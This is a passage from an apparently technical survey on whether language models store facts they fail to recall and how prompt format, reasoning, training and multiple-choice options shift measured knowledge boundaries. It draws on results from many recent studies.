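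Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the link in both directions and can recognise an answer they can't produce. The pattern also held when the researchers included facts that the models did not encode, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. But the answer options may explain some of the pattern. The reverse question about Love and Money asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again, which a reader who knew nothing about either band could rule out. None of the options for the direct question is so easy to rule out. The comparison can't show that recognition is equally good in both directions unless the wrong options are equally tempting in both.

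The result on wording appears to conflict with this view. If recall depends on how closely a question resembles the training text, questions that follow Wikipedia's wording should be easier than natural ones. Calderon and colleagues tested this 104 times, once for each combination of 13 models, thinking on or off, and four pairs of questions. None of the tests showed a significant effect after correction for the number of tests.

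Those tests compared overall success rates under the two wordings, so they could not detect individual facts switching in opposite directions, which would cancel out as facts 6 and 7 did in the grid of ten facts. The correction was also strict enough that, with about 2,000 facts, a single comparison could have missed a difference of about five points if the tests treated the two sets of results as independent.

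Comparing totals can hide how many facts a model recalls in only one direction. About 65% of GPT-5's encoded facts succeeded in both directions, about 18% only when asked directly, and about 9% only in reverse. The totals for the two directions therefore differ by 9 points, although 27% of the facts succeeded in only one. The same could be true of wording. Testing this would require counting the facts that succeed under only one of two wordings, then comparing that count with the number whose result changes when the same wording is run twice.

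### Changing recall without changing the parameters

A model that gives different answers with the same parameters offers more direct evidence for the second view. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used three models in which reasoning can be switched on and off. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If c of n samples are right, the estimate for one question is:

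pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. If 5 of 100 answers are right, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. Pass@k measures how often the model is right when k is low, and whether it can reach the answer at all when k is high.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on two sets of 1,000 questions, and the gain often grew with k. Some of Qwen3-32B's scores on SimpleQA-Verified, a checked version of SimpleQA, nearly doubled. Most of the questions asked for a single fact and needed no chain of deductions. Reasoning did not appear to help more on the minority that needed several steps, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

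At high k, lucky guesses also raise this measure, just as they raise a model's best result across many wordings, so the single-answer results are more convincing. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its single-attempt accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. On EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. One copy of the phrase helped less, so the gain came partly from the extra computation a model performs when it processes more tokens. Very long filler lowered the scores again.

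The content of the reasoning helped too. The researchers listed the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that repeated the question or stated the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. These lists helped more than filler of a similar length. In one case, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly after it received a list of the first nine. The filter removed only statements that tied the answer to the question, so the answer's name could still appear in a list and act as a hint.

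Merely telling a model to think has a much smaller effect. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that reasoned by default. Accuracy on two sets of closed-book questions rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. Switching reasoning off lowered accuracy by about 7 points in the three models where they tried it. If a study of prompt format lets one model reason and not another, that difference can easily outweigh the effect of an added instruction.

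### Training that makes rare answers common

Recall can also improve through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded correct answers given without reasoning. They removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the model could not have learned the tested facts from the rewards. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21% to 34% for Qwen2.5-7B.

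Yang and colleagues took the test questions that each model had failed and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples drawn before training, to see where the gains came from. The trained models correctly answered about 52% of the questions whose right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, but only 6–13% of those whose right answer had never appeared. The untrained models also nearly matched the trained ones when allowed 256 attempts, so training mostly made rare right answers common.

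Better guessing could explain part of the improvement. Training may teach a model which kinds of answers a set of questions tends to have, much as the prompts found by search in Zhong and colleagues' study picked up common answers. However, the gains in *Beyond Reasoning* carried over to other sets of questions, except SimpleQA. Ma and Hewitt also trained a model with reinforcement learning, but let it reason before answering. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, although they acknowledge that it sometimes seems to just guess more accurately after brief reasoning.

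Neither kind of training improved accuracy much on SimpleQA, whose questions are harder. Accuracy stayed at about 4–5% in all three of Yang and colleagues' models and rose only from 3.5% to 4.1% in Ma and Hewitt's. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models gave right answers too rarely for the rewards to reinforce them. The models may also have lacked most of the facts.

Training can also reduce access. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), further training on a specialist subject cut the share of exact free-form answers on TriviaQA from 65% to 44%, while scores on two multiple-choice tests, MedMCQA and MMLU, held steady or rose slightly. These results are consistent with the training damaging recall but not recognition. But the multiple-choice tests asked about different facts, so the results don't show that the model could still recognise the TriviaQA answers it had stopped producing.

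*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) challenges the view that a model holds one copy of a fact that only some prompts reach, although all of the evidence above fits that view. The paper compares the effect of disabling the parts of a model that encode a fact for one task with the effect of disabling the parts that encode it for another. It concludes that task-specific storage is common for facts learned during a model's original training. If so, a model that can pick out an answer in multiple choice but can't write it may have no copy of the fact that it can use for writing, and "stored but inaccessible" would be the wrong description.

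### Whether thinking retrieves the fact or infers it

An answer that a model gives only after thinking may not have been stored at all. Calderon and colleagues show how this could happen with Oasis's first gig. A model might recall that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and infer that the gig was there.

They considered three explanations for the gains from thinking. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it retrieve the fact itself. More variety should produce occasional right answers, not consistent ones. Consistency improved in models trained to think, such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5. In the Gemma3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, occasional successes became more common but consistent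 ones became rarer, so luck may explain much of their gain.

Inference is harder to rule out. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but didn't directly know, and less than 20% of those they didn't encode, which is evidence for retrieval over inference. However, a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts needed to infer it, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge.

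The profile table allows a rough estimate of how much inference contributes. With thinking, GPT-5 could correctly answer questions about roughly 17% of the facts it had not encoded and 64% of those it had encoded but did not recall directly. If inference and guessing worked equally well in both groups, they would account for about a quarter of the recoveries among encoded facts. The true share could be larger, because GPT-5 has presumably encoded more related information about the facts it has stored.

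Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, controlled for guessing more carefully. They supplied only the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Random first tokens lowered accuracy. The correct token is still a hint, since anyone told that the 1900 Olympics took place in a city beginning with "P" might say Paris.

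Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct beginnings of answers, such as "L" for London, with wrong beginnings that suited the same kind of answer and that the model had rated about equally likely. They used questions for which the right beginning was not among the model's leading candidates. If the beginning merely narrowed the choice of answers, the model should have continued both with equal confidence. Four models continued the right one more confidently in 60–67% of cases, against 50% by chance. If a model with no trace of the answer favours each beginning half the time, then the models had some trace of the answer for at least a fifth to a third of these questions. They were usually even more confident when continuing the wrong beginning they would have chosen themselves, which helps explain why a trace isn't enough to produce the answer.

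### Missing or inaccessible

Aijaz and colleagues argue that most unknown facts are missing from the parameters, while Calderon and colleagues argue that most failures in frontier models are failures to recall stored facts. The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

| | Calderon and colleagues | Aijaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2,150, each with one clear answer in both directions | 791,060, mostly obscure, from Arabic Wikipedia |
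| Models | 13, from Gemma3-1B to Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 | Five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters |
| Most helpful cue | About 100 words of the source article | The question and an instruction to be concise |
| Needed to count as known | More than half right on each of four questions | At least 75% right on one question |

Both conclusions could be correct for their own facts and models. The most comparable models are Gemma3-12B in WikiProfile and Gemma-4-12B in Aijaz and colleagues' study. Gemma3-12B directly recalled only 24% of the WikiProfile facts. It had not encoded a little under half of the rest, and had encoded the others but could not directly recall them. Aijaz and colleagues' facts are more obscure, so unencoded facts should make up a larger share of the failures in their study.

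The effect of thinking supports the same conclusion. In WikiProfile, thinking recovered about 18% of the facts that Gemma3-12B encoded but didn't directly know. In Aijaz and colleagues' study, it raised the share of Arabic facts that Gemma-4-12B knew by 2.5 percentage points. If the same 18% recovery rate applied, about 14% of all the facts tested would have been stored but not recalled, out of the more than 90% that the model did not know. The estimate is crude because the models come from different generations and the tests differ, and it would be too low if thinking works less well on very obscure facts. It suggests that many of the unknown facts were missing from the model, but that a sizeable minority may have been stored.

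Aijaz and colleagues found that Gemma-4-12B generated almost twice as much reasoning on unknown Arabic facts as on known ones, an average of 1,062 tokens compared with 561. On unknown facts, 99.6% of the reasoning led to a wrong answer. They point out that this figure follows partly from the definition of an unknown fact. Thinking rarely helped with these facts, but the model never received the source text, the cue that revealed most of the stored facts in WikiProfile.

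### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The next step is to give both tests to the same models on the same facts. Aijaz and colleagues already have the Wikipedia sentence that supports each fact. A researcher could take several thousand facts that Gemma-4-12B missed in all eight attempts, give the model each article up to the answer, and see how often it continues correctly.

The result would need a baseline for guessing. Wikipedia articles on similar subjects written after the model's training ended could provide one, if the facts in them were also new. If the model completed 30% of the old articles and 5% of the new ones, it must have stored many of the facts it had failed to recall. Equal rates would favour Aijaz and colleagues' explanation. Comparing right and wrong first tokens, as Sok and colleagues did, would add a check that depends less on how much the article hints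 at the answer.

In a stricter version, researchers would train two copies of a small model on the same text, except that one copy would never see the articles about half of the facts, or any other text that states them. The researchers would then know which facts each copy had seen. If the copy that had seen the articles completed them no better than the other copy, the test would give no sign that it had retained those facts. Finding no difference would still be weaker evidence than finding one, because a cue that nobody tried might retrieve the facts.

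## The view that a boundary exists only relative to a way of asking

Both views so far treat some failed answers as misleading, because the question either missed a boundary that the model has or failed to retrieve a fact that the model stores. According to the third view, here called the relative view, the test may have missed nothing. In the grid of ten facts, the totals for all four formats can be correct, because they measure different things. "The model knows six of these facts" is incomplete until the format is specified, just as "the station is ten minutes away" is neither true nor false until the speaker adds "on foot" or "by car".

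The best argument for this view is that nobody has ever observed a model's knowledge without a prompt. Even Calderon and colleagues, when they test whether a model has stored a fact, prompt it with about 100 words of a Wikipedia article. With 20 words or 1,000, they would probably have counted a different number of stored facts.

The parameters also don't specify which prompts count as asking about a fact, which was already a difficulty for the first view. A strict judge and a lenient one would therefore draw different boundaries for the same model. Some definitions don't address this choice. According to the survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a model has mastered a fact if it correctly answers "the corresponding question", which implies that each fact has only one.

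### Definitions that name the test

Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, come close to stating the relative view. They call the knowledge boundary a "task-, domain-, and prompting-dependent frontier" between inputs that a model answers reliably and inputs on which it tends to guess. They add that changing the prompt can make an answerable item unanswerable, even though the fact is the same. However, they also write that models encode a great deal of knowledge in their parameters, so in their account the boundary depends on the prompt, but what the model stores does not necessarily do so.

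*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that, for models that grade other models' work, structural changes to a prompt "effectively constitute a new measurement instrument", whose reliability researchers must check separately. It treats typos, line breaks and synonyms as noise that a good instrument should withstand. A moderate version of the relative view could make the same distinction and hold that a boundary depends on a prompt's structure but not on its typos, line breaks or choice of synonyms.

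Another way to avoid claims about hidden knowledge is to measure only behaviour. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) used this approach to measure how well a model acknowledges the limits of its knowledge, which they call epistemic honesty. They asked 14 models 3,000 questions of four kinds: about invented people and things, events after the model's training data ended, very obscure facts, and documents from which they had removed the answer. Their score combines how often a model abstains or hedges, how often it avoids an unqualified false answer, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

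Şenol and colleagues classified all 3,000 questions as outside the boundary by using selection rules rather than testing each model. As a result, their benchmark treats the obscure questions as unknown, even though the models gave unqualified correct answers to 23.6% of them. The researchers accept this because they claim only that such facts are hard for a model to access.

A model's ranking also depended on the kind of question. Nova Pro came tenth on invented people and things but first on the documents with missing answers, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first and eleventh, respectively. So even a purely behavioural score needs a description of the test. All the models received the same prompts, so the study can't show how much a different wording would have changed their scores.

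### What counts as knowing

Philosophers disagree about what knowing a fact requires, which affects how researchers should test for it. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, then applied some of them to one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and one statement, "Platypuses are mammals".

| Definition | A model knows a true statement if | Does Llama-3 know it? |
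|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | It is confident of the statement and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | No |
| Justified true belief | It is confident of the statement and can support it with a valid reason or source | Yes |
| Useful belief | It probably believes the statement and the relevant facts that follow from it | Yes |
| Intellectual virtue | It believes the statement only because it aims at the truth | No verdict |
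| Knowledge bank | Its store of knowledge includes the statement | No verdict |

The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which implies that platypuses are not mammals, so it failed the test of coherence. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, it gave correct reasons, which was enough for justified belief. It also met the definition of useful belief, because the facts that follow from the statement are true most of the time.

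The negative verdict may itself depend on wording. A person who knows about platypuses might still answer no to "Do mammals lay eggs?", taking it as a question about mammals in general. Asking "Do any mammals lay eggs?" might have removed the contradiction.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Most respondents in both groups disagreed with the knowledge-bank definition, which is the closest to the idea that a model stores facts (84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists). They were judging what the word "knowledge" means, not what parameters contain, so this result is not evidence against storage. When asked whether language models know anything at present, 54% of the philosophers said no. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no.

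The platypus example shows that a claim about knowledge needs a definition, and that different definitions require different questions. It doesn't show that knowledge is relative to a prompt format. Once a researcher has chosen a definition, whether the model meets it may not depend on how the question is asked. People also disagree about what it means for a person to know something, but that alone is no reason to think that a student's knowledge depends on the layout of the exam.

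### Properties that show only under some conditions

A defender of the other two views can accept that every test has conditions and still hold that the model has a boundary of its own. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and its solubility in water is a real property even when the salt is dry. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. A model could likewise have a disposition to name the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis first played, even if nobody ever asks. Şenol and colleagues describe honesty as a disposition, although they measure only behaviour.

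Once the sampling settings are fixed, a model's parameters determine how probable the right answer is under every possible prompt, including prompts nobody has tried. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that knowledge is nothing more than a test result. But each combination of fact and prompt has its own probability. To divide facts into known and unknown, someone still has to choose the prompts and a cutoff, just as someone has to specify a solvent before calling a substance soluble.

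The disagreement is then about whether some choice of prompts is better than the rest. The relative view would be true but unimportant if almost every sensible prompt gave the same division between what the model knows and what it doesn't. But if small changes to the prompt greatly changed that division, we could infer little from a boundary measured with one prompt about the boundary measured with another.

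### Six ways to detect a gap

In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested how much such divisions change. They used six gap-detection methods, which classify each question as either known to the model or a gap in its knowledge.

The researchers tested six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers academic subjects, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They used another 1,000 questions from each test to set cutoffs and train the method that needed training. They then changed the prompts by inserting extra spaces, putting a typo in one word, shuffling the answer options, or adding one easy worked example, such as 2 + 2.

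Suppose a method flags 100 of 1,000 questions with each of two prompts, and 40 questions appear on both lists.

- **Decision agreement** is the share of questions that get the same verdict both times. The method flags 40 questions twice and accepts 840 twice, so agreement is 880/1,000 = 0.88.
- **Overlap of flagged questions** is the Jaccard overlap of the two lists, or 40/160 = 0.25.
- **Overlap of accepted questions** is the same ratio for accepted questions, or 840/960 = 0.875.
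- **The harmonic score** is the harmonic mean of the two overlaps, 2 × 0.25 × 0.875 / (0.25 + 0.875) ≈ 0.39. It is low if either overlap is low.

Two random lists of 100 questions would agree on about 82% of the verdicts, because most questions would be on neither list, so agreement of 0.88 is only about six percentage points above chance. The harmonic score for two random lists would be about 0.10. The table gives Mistral-7B's harmonic scores on MMLU, comparing the original prompt with each changed prompt.

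| Method | Flags a question if | Extra spaces | Typo | Shuffled options | One worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model gives its answer a low probability | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Stated confidence | The model reports a low chance of being right | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Trained classifier | A classifier reading the model's activations predicts that it doesn't know | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
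| None of the above | The model picks an added "none of the above" option | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| More information | The model says it needs more information | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Self-reflection | The model judges its own answer false | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Across the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the scores on MMLU ranged from 0.27 to 0.86 for spaces, typos and shuffled options, and from 0.04 to 0.97 for the worked example. Of the first three changes, shuffling the options had the largest effect overall. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. With extra spaces, the none-of-the-above method scored 0.32 on the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 0.47 with 3 billion and 0.23 with 70 billion.

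### Whether the gaps moved or the methods failed

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the more-information method got the lowest score in the table, 0.04, because the model copied a "No" from the prompt. The prompt's worked example showed an easy question, its answer and then "No" when the model was asked whether it needed more information. Judging by the paper's figures, the method flagged about a fifth of the questions without the example and almost none with it. An example like 2 + 2 can't have taught the model the answers to a fifth of the test, so the method must have failed with at least one of the two prompts.

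Poorly chosen cutoffs caused other changes. Some methods use a separate set of questions to decide how low a probability must be to count as a gap. This sometimes produced cutoffs as extreme as 0.98 or 0.01, which flagged nearly every question or nearly none. For the stated-confidence method on HellaSwag with shuffled options, replacing unreasonable cutoffs with 0.5 raised the harmonic score from 0.05 to 0.48.

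The methods also disagreed when the model and prompt were the same. With Mistral on HellaSwag, the trained classifier and the more-information method agreed on only 7% of the questions. Agreement this low mostly means that one method flagged almost every question and the other almost none. Two methods that flagged 95% and 5% of the questions at random would agree on 9.5% of them. The 7% is therefore strong evidence that the methods use different thresholds, but weak evidence about whether they rank the questions differently.

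Abstain F1, the usual score for these methods, can hide such changes. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged questions that are true gaps, and recall, the share of true gaps that the method flags. For self-reflection with Mistral on MMLU, F1 was 0.50 with the original prompt and averaged 0.50 across the variants with spaces, typos and shuffled options, although it was only 0.46 with shuffled options. Two lists of 100 flagged questions can have the same F1 even if they share only 40 questions. If a model has 300 true gaps and each list includes 60 of them, both lists have a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.3.

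Zhao and colleagues attribute the inconsistent results to the methods rather than the models. They share the first view's assumption that small changes to a prompt don't change a model's real knowledge gaps, so a method whose results change must be wrong at least once. Their data support the relative view only if the gaps themselves change with the prompt, or if a gap is nothing more than what a given method detects with a given prompt, and the experiment doesn't establish either.

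Some of the results are compatible with the first of these premises. On Mistral, the token-probability method flagged almost the same questions with a worked example as without one, which is why it scored 0.97. But Mistral gave the same answer both times on only 68% of the questions that the method accepted both times. When two answers to a multiple-choice question differ, at least one is wrong, so the model was wrong at least once on nearly a third of the questions that the method twice accepted as known. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unstable answers may cause some of the inconsistency in the methods.

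Unstable answers could also explain why Abstain F1 hardly changes. In such scores, a question normally counts as a true gap if the model answers it wrongly. If a new prompt changes which questions the model gets wrong, a method that tracked its errors perfectly would flag different questions and keep the same F1. A method that flagged questions haphazardly could give the same result. Researchers could tell the two methods apart by checking whether the method's verdict on a question tends to change when the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

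All six models date from 2023 or 2024 and are weak by current standards, and most are small. The study also used only multiple-choice questions, where reordering the options can change a guess. HellaSwag tests common sense more than memory for facts. The same methods might be more consistent with newer models or free-form answers.

### Splitting the variation into its sources

A researcher doesn't have to settle which prompt is the right one to find out how much the prompt matters. The alternative is to ask about the same facts in many formats and use generalizability theory, the extension of classical test theory mentioned earlier, to estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. The score for one answer is then a sum:

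score = average + fact + format + (fact × format) + noise

The fact term is high for facts that the model tends to get right in every format. The format term measures how much a format makes all facts easier or harder by the same amount. The fact × format interaction covers cases where a format helps with some facts and hurts with others, as multiple choice did with facts 6 and 7 in the grid. The last term is resampling noise.

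Suppose that the variances are 0.12 for facts, 0.06 for the interaction and 0.04 for noise, and that the researcher takes eight samples per format. The stable share is the part of the variation between facts that would carry over to other formats of the same kind. With n formats, it is

0.12 / (0.12 + (0.06 + 0.04/8)/n)

The share is 0.12/0.185, or about 0.65, with one format and 0.12/0.133, or about 0.90, with five. Unlimited samples in one format would raise it only to 0.67, because the interaction would remain.

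This formula omits the format term because a shift that affects every fact equally doesn't change which facts the model knows best. The format term matters much more for the total. Suppose its variance is only 0.001. In a test of 1,000 facts with one format, averaging over the facts shrinks the other terms' combined contribution to the variance to less than 0.0002, but the format still contributes its full 0.001. The choice of format would then typically move the total by about three percentage points, and adding more facts would not reduce this effect.

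This arithmetic is compatible with all three views. Someone who thinks the model has its own boundary can treat the fact term as an estimate of that boundary, while someone who holds the relative view can treat it as an average over a particular set of formats. The difference between these interpretations matters less as the stable share approaches 1.

### Estimates from tests with many prompts

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) estimated these shares for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. It altered the questions in standard tests with typos, extra characters, added context and paraphrases, while keeping the correct answers the same. The changes accounted for about half of the variance in whether an answer was right in most of the open models, and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

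These figures are upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt only once, so they could not separate the effect of the changes from resampling noise. Averaging over five prompts of the same kind would raise the stable share of the variance to about 0.83 if it is half with one prompt, or to about 0.94 if it is three quarters.

How far accuracy fell depended on the kind of change. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful change to individual words or their spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5, the figures were 9.3 and 5.7. Average accuracy over many prompts therefore depends on the mix of typos and clean paraphrases among them.

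Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, scored models deterministically to avoid resampling noise. They tested 15 open models with up to 7 billion parameters on 2,365 science questions from ARC-Easy. Each question appeared in 32 prompts, which combined four instruction wordings, four orders of the answer options, and either no solved examples or two. The stable share was at most 0.65 for every model with one prompt, but averaging over all 32 raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance. It reached only about 0.55 for two models that were close to guessing, since averaging can't reveal a pattern of knowledge that barely exists.

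Li and Ni also propose a rule for deciding which settings to average over. If a reported result specifies a setting, as "two-shot accuracy" specifies the number of examples, the researcher reports a separate result for each value of that setting. If the result doesn't specify the setting and any value could replace any other, as with the order of the options, the researcher averages over it. When in doubt, the researcher keeps the results separate.

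In their own data, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no examples in the prompt and lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two results puts Qwen 6.4 points ahead and hides the reversal. Across four tests, 16 pairs of models reversed order, and averaging put one model ahead in 15 of them.

Even "with two examples" is too vague a description of how a model was asked. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns in a conversation instead of as text before the question. This is good evidence for the relative view, because two researchers could both report "two-shot accuracy" for this model and differ by 22 points.

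The effect of prompts can also be small. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested three models on 200 MMLU questions with four versions of the prompt. Accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% between versions, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared a basic prompt, step-by-step reasoning and a prompt that imitates a document search, and also found that prompts explained little of the variance. Calderon and colleagues' null result for wording also concerned overall success rates.

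Messing's result is compatible with the larger figures in *Brittlebench* because Messing measured an average score, in which opposite changes on individual questions cancel out. Messing also included only prompts that kept the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring the same. This excluded a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter and led to many responses that ran over the length limit. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

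*How many prompts, models, and runs?* leaves the choice of admissible prompts to the researcher. That choice changed the result here by a factor of more than twenty, although few people would object to leaving out a prompt that cuts off the answers. The same rule would also exclude a switch from multiple choice to free-form answers. Romanou and colleagues, like Li and Ni, also kept each question's answer type fixed, so their stable shares apply only within one answer type. A model could have a stable share of 0.9 across many versions of a multiple-choice test and still fail to produce many of the same facts when it has to write the answers itself.

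## Multiple-choice questions against free-form answers

A multiple-choice question puts the correct answer in the prompt, which a test of stored knowledge should avoid because it usually raises scores. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 models the same questions with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when given the options. Many of the questions were mathematical, so a model could check each option by calculation. The gap may be smaller for questions about stored facts.

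*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a 9.2-point gap between multiple-choice and free-form scores across five models on 50 MMLU questions. On ten factual-recall questions the gap was only one point, but ten questions are too few to show whether the options helped. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 pairs of answers that six chatbots gave to news questions. Accuracy fell without options, but the chatbots that did better in one format also did better in the other. The chatbots could look up sources, so this result is only indirect evidence of what they had stored.

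The size of the gap between a model's multiple-choice and free-form scores doesn't show how the options helped. The model may pick the right option by luck, by ruling out the others, or by noticing a clue in their wording. It may also recognise an answer it could not have produced. Only recognition is good evidence that the model has stored the fact.

### Guessing and elimination

Suppose a model can recall 40% of the facts in a test, and each question has four options. If it guesses blindly on the rest, it will get a quarter of them right:

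0.40 + 0.60 × 1/4 = 0.55

A model often has some clue, however. Suppose the options for Oasis's first gig are the Boardwalk, the Haçienda, Wembley Stadium and the Sydney Opera House. A model that has stored nothing about the gig, but has stored that Oasis came from Manchester, can rule out the last two and guess between two Manchester clubs. If it can rule out two options on every question it can't answer from memory, its score is

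0.40 + 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.70

Testers have a standard correction for guessing. With n options, it estimates the share of known facts as

known = (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or chooses at random among all n options. The table shows what happens when that assumption fails. In every row, the model can recall 40% of the facts.

| Wrong options ruled out | Score | Corrected estimate |
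|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 40% |
| One | 60% | 47% |
| Two | 70% | 60% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

Correcting a score for guessing requires knowing how many options the model ruled out, which the score doesn't show. On four-option questions, a score of 70% fits equally well with a model that recalls 60% of the facts and guesses blindly on the rest, one that recalls 55% and always rules out one wrong option on the rest, or one that recalls 40% and always rules out two.

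Small differences from chance are especially hard to interpret. *CLADE* (2026) tested a model with half a billion parameters on facts linking drugs to diseases. Each question offered the true disease and four random ones. On facts that the drug's Wikipedia article did not name, the model chose correctly 25.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. The usual correction for guessing gives an estimate of about 6% of facts known, and *CLADE* attributes the other right answers to luck. But if the model could rule out one wrong option per question, perhaps because it was the wrong kind of illness for that drug, chance would be 25% and the estimate would fall almost to zero.

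Raman and colleagues used the same arithmetic in reverse. They raised each model's free-form score by the points that blind guessing would have earned. Nearly every model still scored higher than this when it saw the options. In the example above, the adjusted free-form score would be 55%, so a model that scored 70% with the options would have 15 points that blind guessing can't explain. Some of this gap may come from models working out their own answer and picking the closest option, but reasoning models did this in only about 23% of the questions they got right only with options.

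A lucky guess is no evidence that the parameters contain the fact. On the view that each model has its own knowledge boundary, such a guess is measurement error. Ruling out wrong options depends on stored facts other than the one being tested, such as where Oasis came from. A rule that counts a fact as known after one success in any format would credit the model with knowing about the gig whether it guessed or ruled out the other options.

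### Clues in the options alone

Some multiple-choice options reveal the correct answer even without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it had not trained on. It reached 39% accuracy on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

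Adding more wrong options did not solve the problem. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten options per question, many of them written by a language model. Random guessing would score 10%, but the trained model scored 41%. Because the model was trained to detect differences between right and wrong options, these figures show how much information the options contain, not how much of it an ordinary model uses.

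Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, showed 12 models without this special training only the answer options, not the question. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, the school science test. The researchers then read 180 explanations that three of the models wrote while choosing. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The hidden question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the engine was correct. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got the question wrong.

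In other explanations, the models used more knowledge. They recalled facts about the options, rejected false statements and tried to infer the missing question. When they tried to infer it on ARC, their question had the same meaning as the real one in 83% of the cases where they chose the correct answer and 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one. The written explanations may not match how the models chose, although they passed several checks. If they are roughly accurate, a model can answer correctly without seeing the question and still use knowledge that the test was meant to measure. However, picking the engine because it is the odd one out is not evidence that a model knows about exothermic reactions.

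### Position and labels

When a model can't recall the answer, it may favour one position or letter. In an extreme case, a model that recalls 40% of the facts would choose A for all the others. If the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, it scores 55%, the same as its expected score if it guessed those answers at random.

Reversing the order of the options would leave that total unchanged but move 30% of the facts across the measured boundary. The 15% that the model had got right only because the answer was A would now be wrong, and another 15%, whose answers had been D, would become right.

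A stable total is therefore weak evidence that order doesn't matter. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) shuffled the options in six tests of video understanding, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points. This makes a strong preference for one position unlikely if the right answers were unevenly placed, but it is weaker evidence against one if they were balanced. In Zhao and colleagues' study, shuffling did change the verdicts on individual questions. Calderon and colleagues guard against the problem by putting the right answer in each position in exactly two of the eight samples. A model that always chose A would then be right only a quarter of the time, well below their threshold for knowing a fact.

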